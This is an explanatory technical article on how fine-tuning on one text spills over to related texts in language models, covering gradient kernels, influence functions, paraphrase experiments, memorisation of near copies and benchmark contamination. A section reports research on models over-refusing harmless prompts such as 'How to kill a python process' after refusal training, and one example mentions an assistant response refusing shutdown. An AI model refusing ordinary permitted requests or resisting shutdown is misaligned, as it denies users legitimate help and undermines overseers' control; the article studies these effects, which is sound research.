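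A training step on the right answer lowers the combined probability of the wrong answers, but it can raise the probability of an individual wrong answer when the answers are not equally likely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.98, and the right answer and another wrong answer 0.01 each. A step on the right answer at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the right answer's probability to 0.0121 and lowers the dominant answer's to 0.977. The other wrong answer's probability rises to 0.0110 because it gains part of the probability that the dominant answer loses.

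Ren and Sutherland use the same constraint to explain why training on one long response lowers the likelihood of others. For complete responses, however, the constraint is extremely weak. In one of their runs, the average log-likelihood of the trained responses rose from about −130 to −90 nats. A response with that gain still has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁹, so all other responses together need to lose no more than that. The constraint matters more at each token, where the trained token may take a sizeable share of probability from its alternatives.

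### Answers longer than one token

For longer answers, the total effect is a sum over pairs of tokens, with one token from the training text and one from the probe. Ren and Sutherland write χ for a prompt and its answer joined together. The change at position m of the probe is then

$$[\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o)]_m = -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} [A(\chi_o)]_m \, [K(\chi_o, \chi_u)]_{m,l} \, [G(\chi_u)]_l + O(\eta^2)$$

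where L is the number of tokens in the trained answer. K now depends on the answers as well as the prompts, because the model predicts each token from the prompt and all the answer tokens before it. Two different answers to one prompt can therefore have a strong or weak link. The formula assumes teacher forcing, so it describes changes in the likelihood of a fixed text and not the text that the model would generate.

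The sum shows why training on one answer can either raise or lower the likelihood of a rewording. After training on "Google bought it" as the answer to "Who bought YouTube?", the probe "The buyer was Google" tends to lose likelihood at its first token, where "The" competes with "Google". But training raises the probability of "Google" after "The buyer was" if the model represents that context much as it represents the original question.

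### What makes the kernel large

Ren and colleagues trace the kernel to different parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The last layer, or readout, turns a hidden state (the model's internal summary of the context) into logits. Write g for the gap with its sign reversed, h for the hidden state and W for the readout weights. For one pair of tokens, the first-order change is

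$$\Delta \approx \eta \left[ (g_o \cdot g_u)(h_o \cdot h_u) + (W^\top g_o)^\top J_o J_u^\top (W^\top g_u) \right]$$

The first term comes from the readout and has the same form as the three-answer example. It is large when the two contexts have similar hidden states and the two gaps involve the same tokens. The second term comes from all the layers before the readout, and J describes how the hidden state responds to changes in their weights. In this term, two different tokens can affect each other if their readout weights are similar, so raising the probability of one word can also raise that of a related word.

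Translations share a meaning but few tokens, so they can be used to test whether the second term matters. Ren and colleagues approximated both terms from hidden states and predictions, without computing gradients, and used the result to match English test questions to their translations in four languages. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the readout term alone found the right match for 48.8% of MMLU questions and 44.5% of GSM8K questions. Adding the second term raised this to 62.5% and 60.0%. HyperINF, an existing method that uses gradients, was better on MMLU at 69.4% but worse on GSM8K at 37.0%. The results suggest that the kernel reflects some similarity of meaning across languages, but they don't measure how much training on one version changes the other.

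The approximation also includes a term that counts the words two contexts have in common, because texts with the same words use the same entries in the model's input layer. Removing this term hardly changed the ranking of text pairs, with a correlation usually above 0.999. Wording still matters, because the hidden states depend on the words, but this result suggests that shared words have their effect mainly through the way later layers process them.

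Hidden states in language models usually have positive inner products, even for different contexts. An unrelated text in a real model is therefore unlikely to have a similarity of exactly zero, unlike the one in the worked example. A step that raises a token's probability in one context tends to raise it slightly in many others.

### Why training on an answer can make its question more likely

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss usually leaves out the prompt, so training never directly rewards the model for predicting the question. The question's likelihood can still change, because the model uses the same weights to predict both. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, apply the inner-product formula to a question Q and its answer:

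$$\Delta \log P(Q) \approx \eta \, \nabla \log P(\text{answer} \mid Q) \cdot \nabla \log P(Q)$$

If the two gradients have a positive inner product, training on the answer makes the question more likely. Both probabilities can rise together because one is the probability of the question and the other is the probability of the answer given the question. But the inner product is not guaranteed to be positive, and Barbero and colleagues present the idea as speculation, without measuring the gradients.

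Barbero and colleagues proposed accidental alignment of gradients as a possible explanation for why models could reproduce questions from their fine-tuning data. When they gave a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model only the markers that open a user's turn, many of the questions it wrote were nearly identical to ones in its fine-tuning set. Earlier training is another possible explanation. They found that the model was much more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared in its earlier training data, where the loss would normally include the question.

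A second case involves reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces those that earn a higher reward. Barbero and colleagues compared Open-Reasoner-Zero with its base model, Qwen2.5 7B. Many of the training questions were more likely under the trained model, and the probability of some had risen from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, a gain of 13.8 nats. They did not establish why. Because they compared the trained model only with its base model, the rise could also reflect a general shift towards mathematical questions. Comparing it with a matched copy trained on other questions would help separate this shift from the effect of training on these particular questions.

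A large rise in a question's likelihood is harder to explain under reinforcement learning. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, show that the effect of training on an answer on another text's likelihood is the inner product of the two texts' gradients multiplied by the answer's advantage, a measure of how much better the answer did than expected. A negative advantage reverses the effect. If the gradients of good and bad answers were equally similar to the question's, their effects would largely cancel out. The question would become more likely only if the gradients of the reinforced answers were more closely aligned with its own.

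Repetition is one possible source of alignment. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, the model begins its solution by copying the whole polynomial division from the question. Training on such an answer directly raises the likelihood of the question's tokens, though in a context that already contains them. Whether it also raises the likelihood of the question on its own would depend on the kernel.

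### Where the approximation weakens

The first-order formula becomes less accurate with larger steps. In the three-answer example, it overestimates the gain on the trained input by 22% at a learning rate of 1, but by less than 2% at a rate of 0.1. In a real network, the formula's error also depends on how sharply the logits respond to changes in the weights, so no single learning rate keeps it accurate for every model.

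Over many steps, the gap on the training text shrinks as the model learns it. A second step in the same example adds only 0.222 nats on the trained input, compared with 0.547 for the first. Later steps on other texts also alter the effect of earlier ones. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, use an extended formula for how much a plain step on u at time t lowers the loss on o at the end of training, at time T:

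$$\eta_t \, \nabla L_o(\theta_T)^\top \left[ \prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \right] \nabla L_u(\theta_t)$$

H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the batch at step k, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The product in the brackets carries the effect of the original step through all the later ones. The symmetry no longer holds in general, because the two gradients come from different points in training. A simpler method, TracIn, leaves out the bracketed product and adds up the inner products of the gradients at several saved points in training.

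Tiny effects at each step can still add up. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that should answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Fine-tuning it on worked solutions to GSM8K problems repeatedly makes openings such as "To solve this" more likely, and each time makes the letters slightly less likely. Skipping the tokens with the largest gaps barely affected this drift, because no single step caused it. Using a different response format for the new training largely preserved the model's original way of answering.

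The kernel can also change during training. According to the short technical note *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs*, the kernel is guaranteed to stay constant only in infinitely wide networks under certain conditions. Ren and Sutherland think a constant kernel may be too strong an assumption for fine-tuning language models, and assume only that the relative influence of a training text on different probes stays fairly stable.

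Even that weaker assumption may fail when a model learns a new way of solving a task. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 29. Some time after the network had learned all the training examples, its accuracy on new ones rose abruptly from 0% to 100%. A new group of dominant patterns appeared in the kernel at the same point, so training on one sum began to affect other sums differently.

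The kernel seems to change in language models too. Nguyen and colleagues thought computing it would take too much computation, so they tracked how much each step changed the likelihood of responses outside the training batch. These changes grew during reinforcement learning, which they attribute to the gradients on different problems becoming more alike. Correct solutions that the original model had produced for other problems became less likely, even though average accuracy improved.

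Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, or a variant called AdamW, rather than with plain gradient steps. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move much further than they would under plain gradient steps. These scaling factors depend on past gradients and on the current one, so the symmetry need not hold. Fixed factors would preserve it, because they would only change how much each weight counts in the inner product.

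With Adam, training on text u can affect text o differently than training on o affects u, and this asymmetry is clearest early in training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) approximates early Adam steps by the sign of the gradient, so that every weight moves by the same amount, η. The change in the loss on o then depends on the inner product of o's gradient with the signs of u's gradient, and swapping the two texts can change this value. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0.1) on u and (0.1, −1) on o. Their inner product is zero, so a plain gradient step on either text leaves the loss on the other unchanged to first order. With sign steps, training on u raises the loss on o by 0.9η, while training on o lowers the loss on u by 0.9η.

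Adam also makes it harder to separate the effects of texts in the same batch. The first-order effects add up under plain gradient steps, but Adam's update is not proportional to the gradient, so the effect of one text depends on the others. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes software for tracing model behaviour to training data, notes that computing a text's update also requires the optimiser's running averages from the training step that used the text. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which can change predictions whatever the training text is.

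*OptiSelect* (2026) describes LESS, an earlier method that adapts TracIn to Adam and consistently selected better fine-tuning data than TracIn without this change for models trained with Adam. Deng and colleagues tested the accuracy of predicted effects more directly by removing one text from one training step, repeating the rest of the training and recording the change in the final loss on another text. They then calculated how well two formulas ranked the training texts by this effect, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect ranking. They trained all the models in the table with AdamW.

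| Model and training data | Learning rate | Formula for plain steps | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser in the formula and lowering the learning rate each improved the ranking in every case. But for the Llama model at the higher rate, which is not unusually high for fine-tuning, even the corrected formula ranked the texts poorly. These correlations describe effects at the end of training, so they include errors from all the later steps. A one-step prediction should be more accurate, but it is not enough on its own to determine how a full fine-tuning run will change a paraphrase's likelihood.

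## Whether paraphrases produce similar gradients

If a model's gradients on a text and its paraphrase are similar, a small training step on one should make the other more likely. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether a paraphrase's gradient is more similar to the original's gradient than to the gradients of other texts. They used an open OLMo model with 1.2 billion parameters and 988 prompt-answer pairs from its fine-tuning data. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased both the prompt and the answer in each pair. For example, "Can brain cells move?" became "Are brain cells capable of moving?", and the opening of an answer changed from "The question is relatively broad" to "The inquiry is quite extensive".

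Each reworded pair was compared with five candidates from the 988 originals, always including the true one. The candidates were chosen with BM25, a search-engine score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The true original's gradient had the highest cosine similarity to the reworded pair's gradient in 99.3% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. In some of the few failures, GPT-4o-mini had carried out the prompt instead of rewording it, for instance by translating a German sentence when the prompt asked for a translation.

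A second version of the test kept the reworded prompt but used a new answer written by the OLMo model. The true original came first in 21.8% of cases. With 988 trials, guessing would usually score between 17.5% and 22.5%, so this result is no better than chance.

The new answer may have said something different from the original. Another possible explanation is that the model wrote the new answer itself. When a model draws each token at random from its predictions, the gap between prediction and token is zero on average, so the gradient on one such answer depends largely on which tokens the model happened to draw. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

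The answers were also much longer than the prompts, with a median of 369 tokens against 21, so the gradients probably depended mostly on the answers. In the first version, the original may have been identifiable mostly from the reworded answer. Giving every prompt the same short answer would show more clearly whether rewording a prompt preserves the gradient.

### Results by model component

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Hinterleitner and colleagues repeated the test using the gradient of one weight matrix at a time. The table gives the accuracy for each type of matrix, averaged over the model's 16 layers. The model has only one embedding layer, which stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary.

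| Part of the model | Prompt and answer reworded | Prompt reworded, new answer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, down projection | 0.993 | 0.235 |
| MLP, gate projection | 0.992 | 0.256 |
| MLP, up projection | 0.991 | 0.247 |
| Attention, output | 0.992 | 0.245 |
| Attention, query | 0.976 | 0.255 |
| Attention, value | 0.980 | 0.198 |
| Attention, key | 0.916 | 0.208 |
| Embedding layer | 0.993 | 0.231 |
| Whole model | 0.993 | 0.218 |

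When both the prompt and the answer were reworded, gradients from almost any part of the model were enough to find the original. When the answer was new, gradients from the MLP matrices and the attention query and output matrices did slightly better than chance. Early and late layers also did better than middle ones.

Hinterleitner and colleagues searched for the best combination of matrices by adding one at a time. Accuracy reached 99.8% on the reworded pairs with less than 5% of the model's weights. The best combination for new answers reached about 36%. These figures may be somewhat too high for other texts, because the search chose matrices by their accuracy on the same task. A combination that finds originals more accurately also may not predict spillover better. If fine-tuning changes all the weights, the inner product over all of them, including those that make retrieval harder, determines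 the first-order effect.

### First place with a small cosine

Hinterleitner and colleagues report how often the original ranked first, but not its cosine similarity to the paraphrase. The original would rank first if its cosine with the paraphrase were 0.8 and the other candidates' were 0.3, but also if the values were 0.05 and 0.01. Even small differences can produce a reliable ranking, because two random directions in a space of 1.2 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.00003.

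If the gradients for the training text and the paraphrase are equally long, the first-order gain on the paraphrase is the gain on the training text multiplied by the cosine between the gradients. A step that raises the training text's log-likelihood by 1 nat would then raise the paraphrase's by 0.8 nats if the cosine is 0.8, but by only 0.05 nats if it is 0.05. An accuracy of 99.3% is therefore compatible with either strong or very weak spillover.

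### Influence functions

The inner product of two gradients predicts the effect of a single step. An influence function instead estimates how a fully trained model would differ if its training set had included one more text. Suppose a model's weights minimise its average loss over N training texts. Adding text u shifts that minimum, and the log-likelihood of a probe o changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(o) \approx \frac{1}{N} \, \nabla L_o^\top H^{-1} \nabla L_u$$

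H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Without it, the formula is the plain inner product multiplied by a constant. The inverse of H makes directions in which the loss curves steeply count for less, and directions in which it is nearly flat count for more. Changing the model's weights in a steeply curved direction quickly makes other training texts less likely, so training on those texts pulls the weights back.

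This correction can reverse the sign of the predicted effect. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The loss gradient is (1, 0.2) on u and (1, −0.2) on o. Their plain inner product is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, so one step on u makes o more likely. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so adding u to the training set would eventually make o less likely.

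The formula assumes that training has reached a single minimum, which is rarely true of language models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore used an approximation of H that can always be inverted. Their estimates describe only how a finished model would change if it became better at predicting u while a penalty kept its weights and other predictions close to their current values. Retraining a large model for each text would have taken too much computation, so they checked the estimates against a direct numerical solution of that problem. The estimates agreed with the solution better than plain inner products did. In a model with 810 million parameters, the passages with the highest inner products had no noticeable connection to the text under study.

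### Influence by model size, language and word order

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For each response they studied, they searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text for ones that would make the response more likely.

In the smallest model, the top passages often shared a string of words with the response and little else. For a response in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down, one passage was about a government with "no right to continue existing". For a word problem about selling clips, one was from a court case about the clips on an elevator. In the largest model, the top passages included a story about a spaceship's computer parting from its crew for the shutdown response, and a worked calculation of an average for the word problem. Model size mattered less for simple facts. When the response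 named the Consumer Price Index as a measure of inflation, the top passages often stated that fact even in the smallest model.

These examples may understate the role of wording. Grosse and colleagues generally left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these passages often looked irrelevant. Shared words may really have caused the influence of some of them.

They also tested whether influence carried over to other languages. They took the ten most influential English passages for each of two responses, then translated the prompts and responses into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

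Grosse and colleagues found that reversing the order of a statement greatly reduced its influence, even in large models. They invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much training on various sentences would help a model complete it with the name. Rewordings remained influential if they kept the meaning and put the name last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence. Removing the description of the office from that sentence did not reduce its influence further, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

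Order also mattered for translations. One passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 nats on an English-to-Mandarin translation. Putting the Mandarin first reduced the influence to 0.030 nats, close to the 0.020 nats for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent the preceding words, while its upper layers form its predictions. If so, training the model to predict a person's office from their name would change different weights from training it to predict the name from the office. They caution that influence functions describe small changes to the finished model, so a full training run might still teach a model to connect the two orders.

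### Tests against retraining

A more direct test is to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. Deng and colleagues did this by removing one text at a time and got mixed results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

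Predictions for large groups of texts have been more accurate. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "themselves" and a plural subject. They trained five small models on Wikipedia text and tested whether each preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 with the highest estimated influence, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model from the same initial weights.

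Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every pattern and in all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but removing those chosen for a different pattern lowered it by only 0.3.

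Influence functions are less successful at finding the source of a fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, they removed every sentence that named both places. If one of the names was rare enough, they also removed sentences that mentioned it without the other. For the 261 facts that only the first model learned, they checked whether influence estimates would find the removed sentences.

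In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact named both of its entities, and the best result on a second corpus was 35%. With K-FAC, the most consistent of the three methods tested, about two thirds of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two entities. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight. Cosine similarity also divides by gradient length. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest method throughout.

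Sentences that name only one entity may still have helped the models learn the fact, so the low percentages do not prove that the estimates were wrong. Removing all the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only about three points, which suggests that the models learned or guessed many of these facts from less direct evidence.

Simpler methods were more competitive in an earlier study of text classifiers. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) removed the 500 training examples each method ranked most important to a prediction, then retrained the classifier. On film reviews, the probability of the original prediction fell by 0.53 with influence functions, 0.52 with plain inner products of gradients and up to 0.54 with the similarity of hidden states. Removing random examples lowered it by 0.02. On an entailment task,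 plain inner products produced the largest drop, 0.45, while hidden states produced a drop of at most 0.31. The classifiers had only two or three possible outputs, and the researchers used only the last layer's gradients, so the good results for inner products may not extend to models that generate text.

### Shared words and sentence length

A paraphrase usually shares many words with its original and is about as long. Either similarity could make the gradients similar, even if the model had not connected the two meanings. In *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022) tested this possibility for a model's activations, the values its neurons take while it processes a text. They gave an English-to-German translation model pairs of active and passive sentences, such as "She took the book" and "The book was taken by her".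 Many neurons had strongly correlated activations on the two versions.

One control replaced each sentence's words with random ones but kept the number of tokens the same. Part of the correlation remained, because the model adds the same position signals to any two sentences of equal length. Another control kept the words but removed the position signals, and this reproduced the rest of the pattern. Sentences that had only the active voice in common showed little correlation. Similar words and lengths therefore explained most of the similarity between paraphrases.

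Gradients depend on activations, so the finding by Hinterleitner and colleagues needs the same control. They provide part of it by using BM25 to choose candidates that share words with the paraphrase. But a reworded answer of several hundred tokens is likely to keep names, numbers and technical terms from the original, so it is likely to share more words with the original than with any other candidate. They do not report how often word overlap alone would have found the original. Gradients from the embedding layer, which depend closely on which tokens a text contains, were as accurate as gradients from the whole model (99.3%). This accuracy is therefore weak evidence that similar meaning produces similar gradients. A stricter test would include candidates that contain more of the paraphrase's words but have a different meaning, such as the reversed sentences in the PAWS dataset.

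The word-order results pass this control, since the reversed sentence about Zorald Pfaff contained the same words as the original. However, the reversed sentence also stated the same fact, so its low influence counts against an explanation based on meaning too. The cross-language results are better evidence for meaning because the passages and the translated responses shared few words, but they are based on only two responses, with ten passages for each.

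The evidence is strongest for grammar. The influential sentences that Dai and colleagues removed shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random sentences did. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores instead reduced accuracy less, even though their word-overlap score was about twice that of the influential sentences.

Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, compared gradient similarity with the effects of fine-tuning. They used 67 grammatical patterns and models with 27 million to 203 million parameters. For each pattern, they took pairs of sentences that differed only in a small grammatical error and subtracted the gradient on the incorrect sentence from the gradient on the correct one. This removed much of the effect of the words the sentences shared. They then fine-tuned a model on each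 pattern with these gradient differences and measured how its accuracy changed on the other patterns.

Gradient similarity predicted spillover between grammatical patterns much better than shared vocabulary did. The cosine between the gradient differences for two patterns correlated with the change in accuracy at about 0.7. Shared vocabulary correlated with the cosine at only about 0.2 and with the change in accuracy at 0.16. These gradients were averages over hundreds of sentence pairs, so the relation may be weaker for a single text and its paraphrase.

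### Why refusals spread to harmless prompts

Models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests often start refusing harmless ones that look similar, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used gradient similarity to explain this. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. During training, they tracked the size of the empirical neural tangent kernel between different kinds of prompts. To make this practical, they approximated the kernel and considered only the first token of the response, which largely determines whether a model refuses.

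The kernel between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was large from the start and stayed fairly stable, so each step that made the model more likely to refuse a harmful prompt could also make it more likely to refuse a look-alike. Even for an ordinary prompt about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

Lu and colleagues then tried to reduce the similarity before teaching the model to refuse. They froze the later layers and trained the layers up to about the middle of the model to give harmful prompts and look-alikes different activations, which reduced the kernel between the two. They then applied the same refusal training. The table shows the results on OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless look-alikes not used in training, and on five sets of harmful prompts.

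| Model | Look-alikes answered, refusal training only | Look-alikes answered, with the extra stage | Safe responses to harmful prompts, refusal training only | Safe responses to harmful prompts, with the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

All three models answered more of the harmless prompts, with little or no loss of safety. Adding look-alikes with ordinary answers to the refusal training, instead of using the extra stage, raised the share answered by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 53% but did not help the other two models. The extra stage slightly lowered most general-knowledge test scores and may have reduced refusals in ways other than changing the kernel.

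The kernel measure gives the strength of the link between two prompts but not its direction, so it cannot show by itself whether refusals will become more or less likely. Lu and colleagues also averaged it over only 25 prompts of each kind.

The harmful prompts in the training data all have similar answers, so a refusal learned on one can transfer word for word to another. That makes refusals a cleaner test of prompt similarity than long answers that differ from prompt to prompt. But harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones often share both their vocabulary and their subject matter. To find out which causes the refusals to spread, an experimenter could compare how often the model refuses harmless prompts that use words like "kill" in an unrelated sense and harmless prompts about violence that avoid such words.

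## When similar wording and similar meaning come apart

An ordinary paraphrase shares both words and meaning with the original, so it cannot show which of the two causes training on one text to change predictions on the other. Three other kinds of training text help separate them. A near copy keeps most of a passage's words but may change its meaning. A reworded test question keeps the problem and its answer but changes the words. A denial repeats the words of a claim while rejecting it.

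### Near copies of a passage

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near copies add to a model's memory of a passage. They used Llama 2 to generate 200 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted half of them in 100 public-domain books. Each inserted passage appeared ten times in one book, once unchanged and nine times altered. They then trained several existing models on the books for one pass and scored each model on the original passages.

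The score is the model's loss on a passage divided by Llama 2's loss on it, which allows for some passages being easier to predict. If training on the hidden passages had an effect, they should score lower than the 100 passages left out. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hidden passage scores lower than a randomly chosen left-out one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In an earlier experiment on another model, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found an AUC of 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for one. With four tokens changed in each altered copy, the AUC was still 0.87.

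These values depend heavily on the model's size and the learning rate. For the 2026 experiments, Shilov and colleagues therefore also trained models on different numbers of exact copies, and found the number ν that gave the same AUC as the altered set. The value of each altered copy, relative to an exact one, is then

$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{10 - 1}$$

The formula subtracts one because every set includes the original once. In one run, changing ten tokens per copy gave the same AUC as 6.36 exact copies, so each altered copy counted as 0.60 of an exact one. The table gives averages over five runs for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. A second language model chose the "plausible" replacements, which were likely to fit the context.

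| Altered copies | Tokens shared with the original, out of 100 | Value of each copy (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 plausible replacements | 95 | 0.78 |
| 10 plausible replacements | 90 | 0.65 |
| 10 random replacements | 90 | 0.54 |
| 15 random replacements | 85 | 0.43 |
| 25 plausible replacements | 75 | 0.40 |
| 50 plausible replacements | 50 | 0.19 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 73 | 0.34 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral 7B | 56 | 0.21 |
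| Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B | 37 | 0.13 |

Nine paraphrases by GPT-4o added about as much as three exact copies, and nine by Llama 3 added about as much as one copy. Copies garbled with 15 random tokens added more than any of the paraphrases. Three other models, with one to three billion parameters, gave similar results for near copies.

Meaning seems to have contributed little. Copies with ten plausible replacements were worth only 0.11 more than copies with ten random ones, and even this difference may come from fluency, since a word that fits the context can still change the meaning, as when "evening" replaces "morning". The GPT-4o paraphrases were worth slightly less than copies with 25 plausible replacements, which shared about as many tokens with the original. However, paraphrases also reorder words. When Shilov and colleagues shuffled a passage so that a tenth of its token pairs changed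 order, the value of a copy fell to about 0.53. The loss from reordering could therefore hide a modest benefit from shared meaning. Still, near copies of almost nonsensical passages were worth about as much as near copies of ordinary ones, so the effect does not require meaning.

The shared words don't have to be next to each other. Copies with one random token inserted after every 20 original tokens had a value of 0.83, compared with 0.48 when the same 20-token pieces were scattered through the books.

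Training on near copies also affected what the models wrote. Shilov and colleagues gave a larger GPT-Neo model, with 2.7 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared its continuation with the original using BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.31 after training on ten exact copies, 0.17 when nine of the ten had ten replacements each, and 0.06 after training on a single copy. All these tests measure how well a model has learned the original wording, so a model could have learned the content of a paraphrase without doing better on any of them.

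### Reworded test questions

Researchers can use test questions to check whether a model has learned an answer rather than a string of words. If these questions get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score overstates its ability. Developers usually look for contamination by searching for matching strings, which misses reworded questions.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how much training on such questions can raise a score. They used a language model to reword or translate the questions in three tests: MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (programming problems). They then trained Llama 2 models on the new versions of MMLU and GSM8K, and CodeLlama models on the new versions of HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of original questions that the models answered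 correctly. The MMLU results are for versions in which the answer options were also reworded or translated.

| Test | Model size | Before training | After reworded items | After translated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 | 74.3 (Chinese) |
| MMLU | 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| GSM8K | 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 | Not tested |
| GSM8K | 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | Not tested |
| HumanEval | 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 | 45.7 (the language C) |
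| HumanEval | 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (the language C) |

Models trained on the exact questions scored 100%, so rewording preserved much of the gain but not all. The Chinese results are good evidence that training on a question can improve answers to another with the same meaning, since the training and test questions had few words in common. Shared wording still helped. When Yang and colleagues translated only the question and left the options in English, the 7B model scored 91.1% instead of 74.3%. The GSM8K rewordings may also have been easy to recognise. In one published example, the reworded question keeps Janet, her ducks, her muffins and all four numbers.

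Yang and colleagues did not hold out any questions to measure how much the models had improved at the tests in general. They also trained for 16 passes over the MMLU questions, which is unusually many. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Hubble*, where they mixed paraphrased MMLU questions into 100 billion tokens of pretraining text. Their models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, could not answer the original questions. They suggest that a handful of test examples in pretraining is too little for a model to generalise from. So training on a reworded question can teach a model the answer to the original, but it doesn't always do so.

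### Gains on unseen questions

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, included the missing test on held-back questions. They studied semantic duplicates. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the problem. This definition is broader than paraphrase. For instance, a documented piece of code that flattens a nested list duplicates a problem that asks for such a function, even if the wording and variable names differ.

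Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found at least one semantic duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

To measure the effect, they split each test in half and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on versions of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original problems from both halves. Besides MBPP, they used MuSR, which has long stories that require several steps of reasoning, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Each cell after the first two gives accuracy on the half used for training, then on the unseen half.

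| Test | Before training | After exact copies | After semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |

The MuSR range covers three ways of making duplicates. The ZebraLogic figures are for simple paraphrases. Accuracy was lower, about 28% on both halves, when the paraphrases were combined with shuffled clues and new categories. Olmo 3 had already been trained on exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic problems, so those results are hard to interpret.

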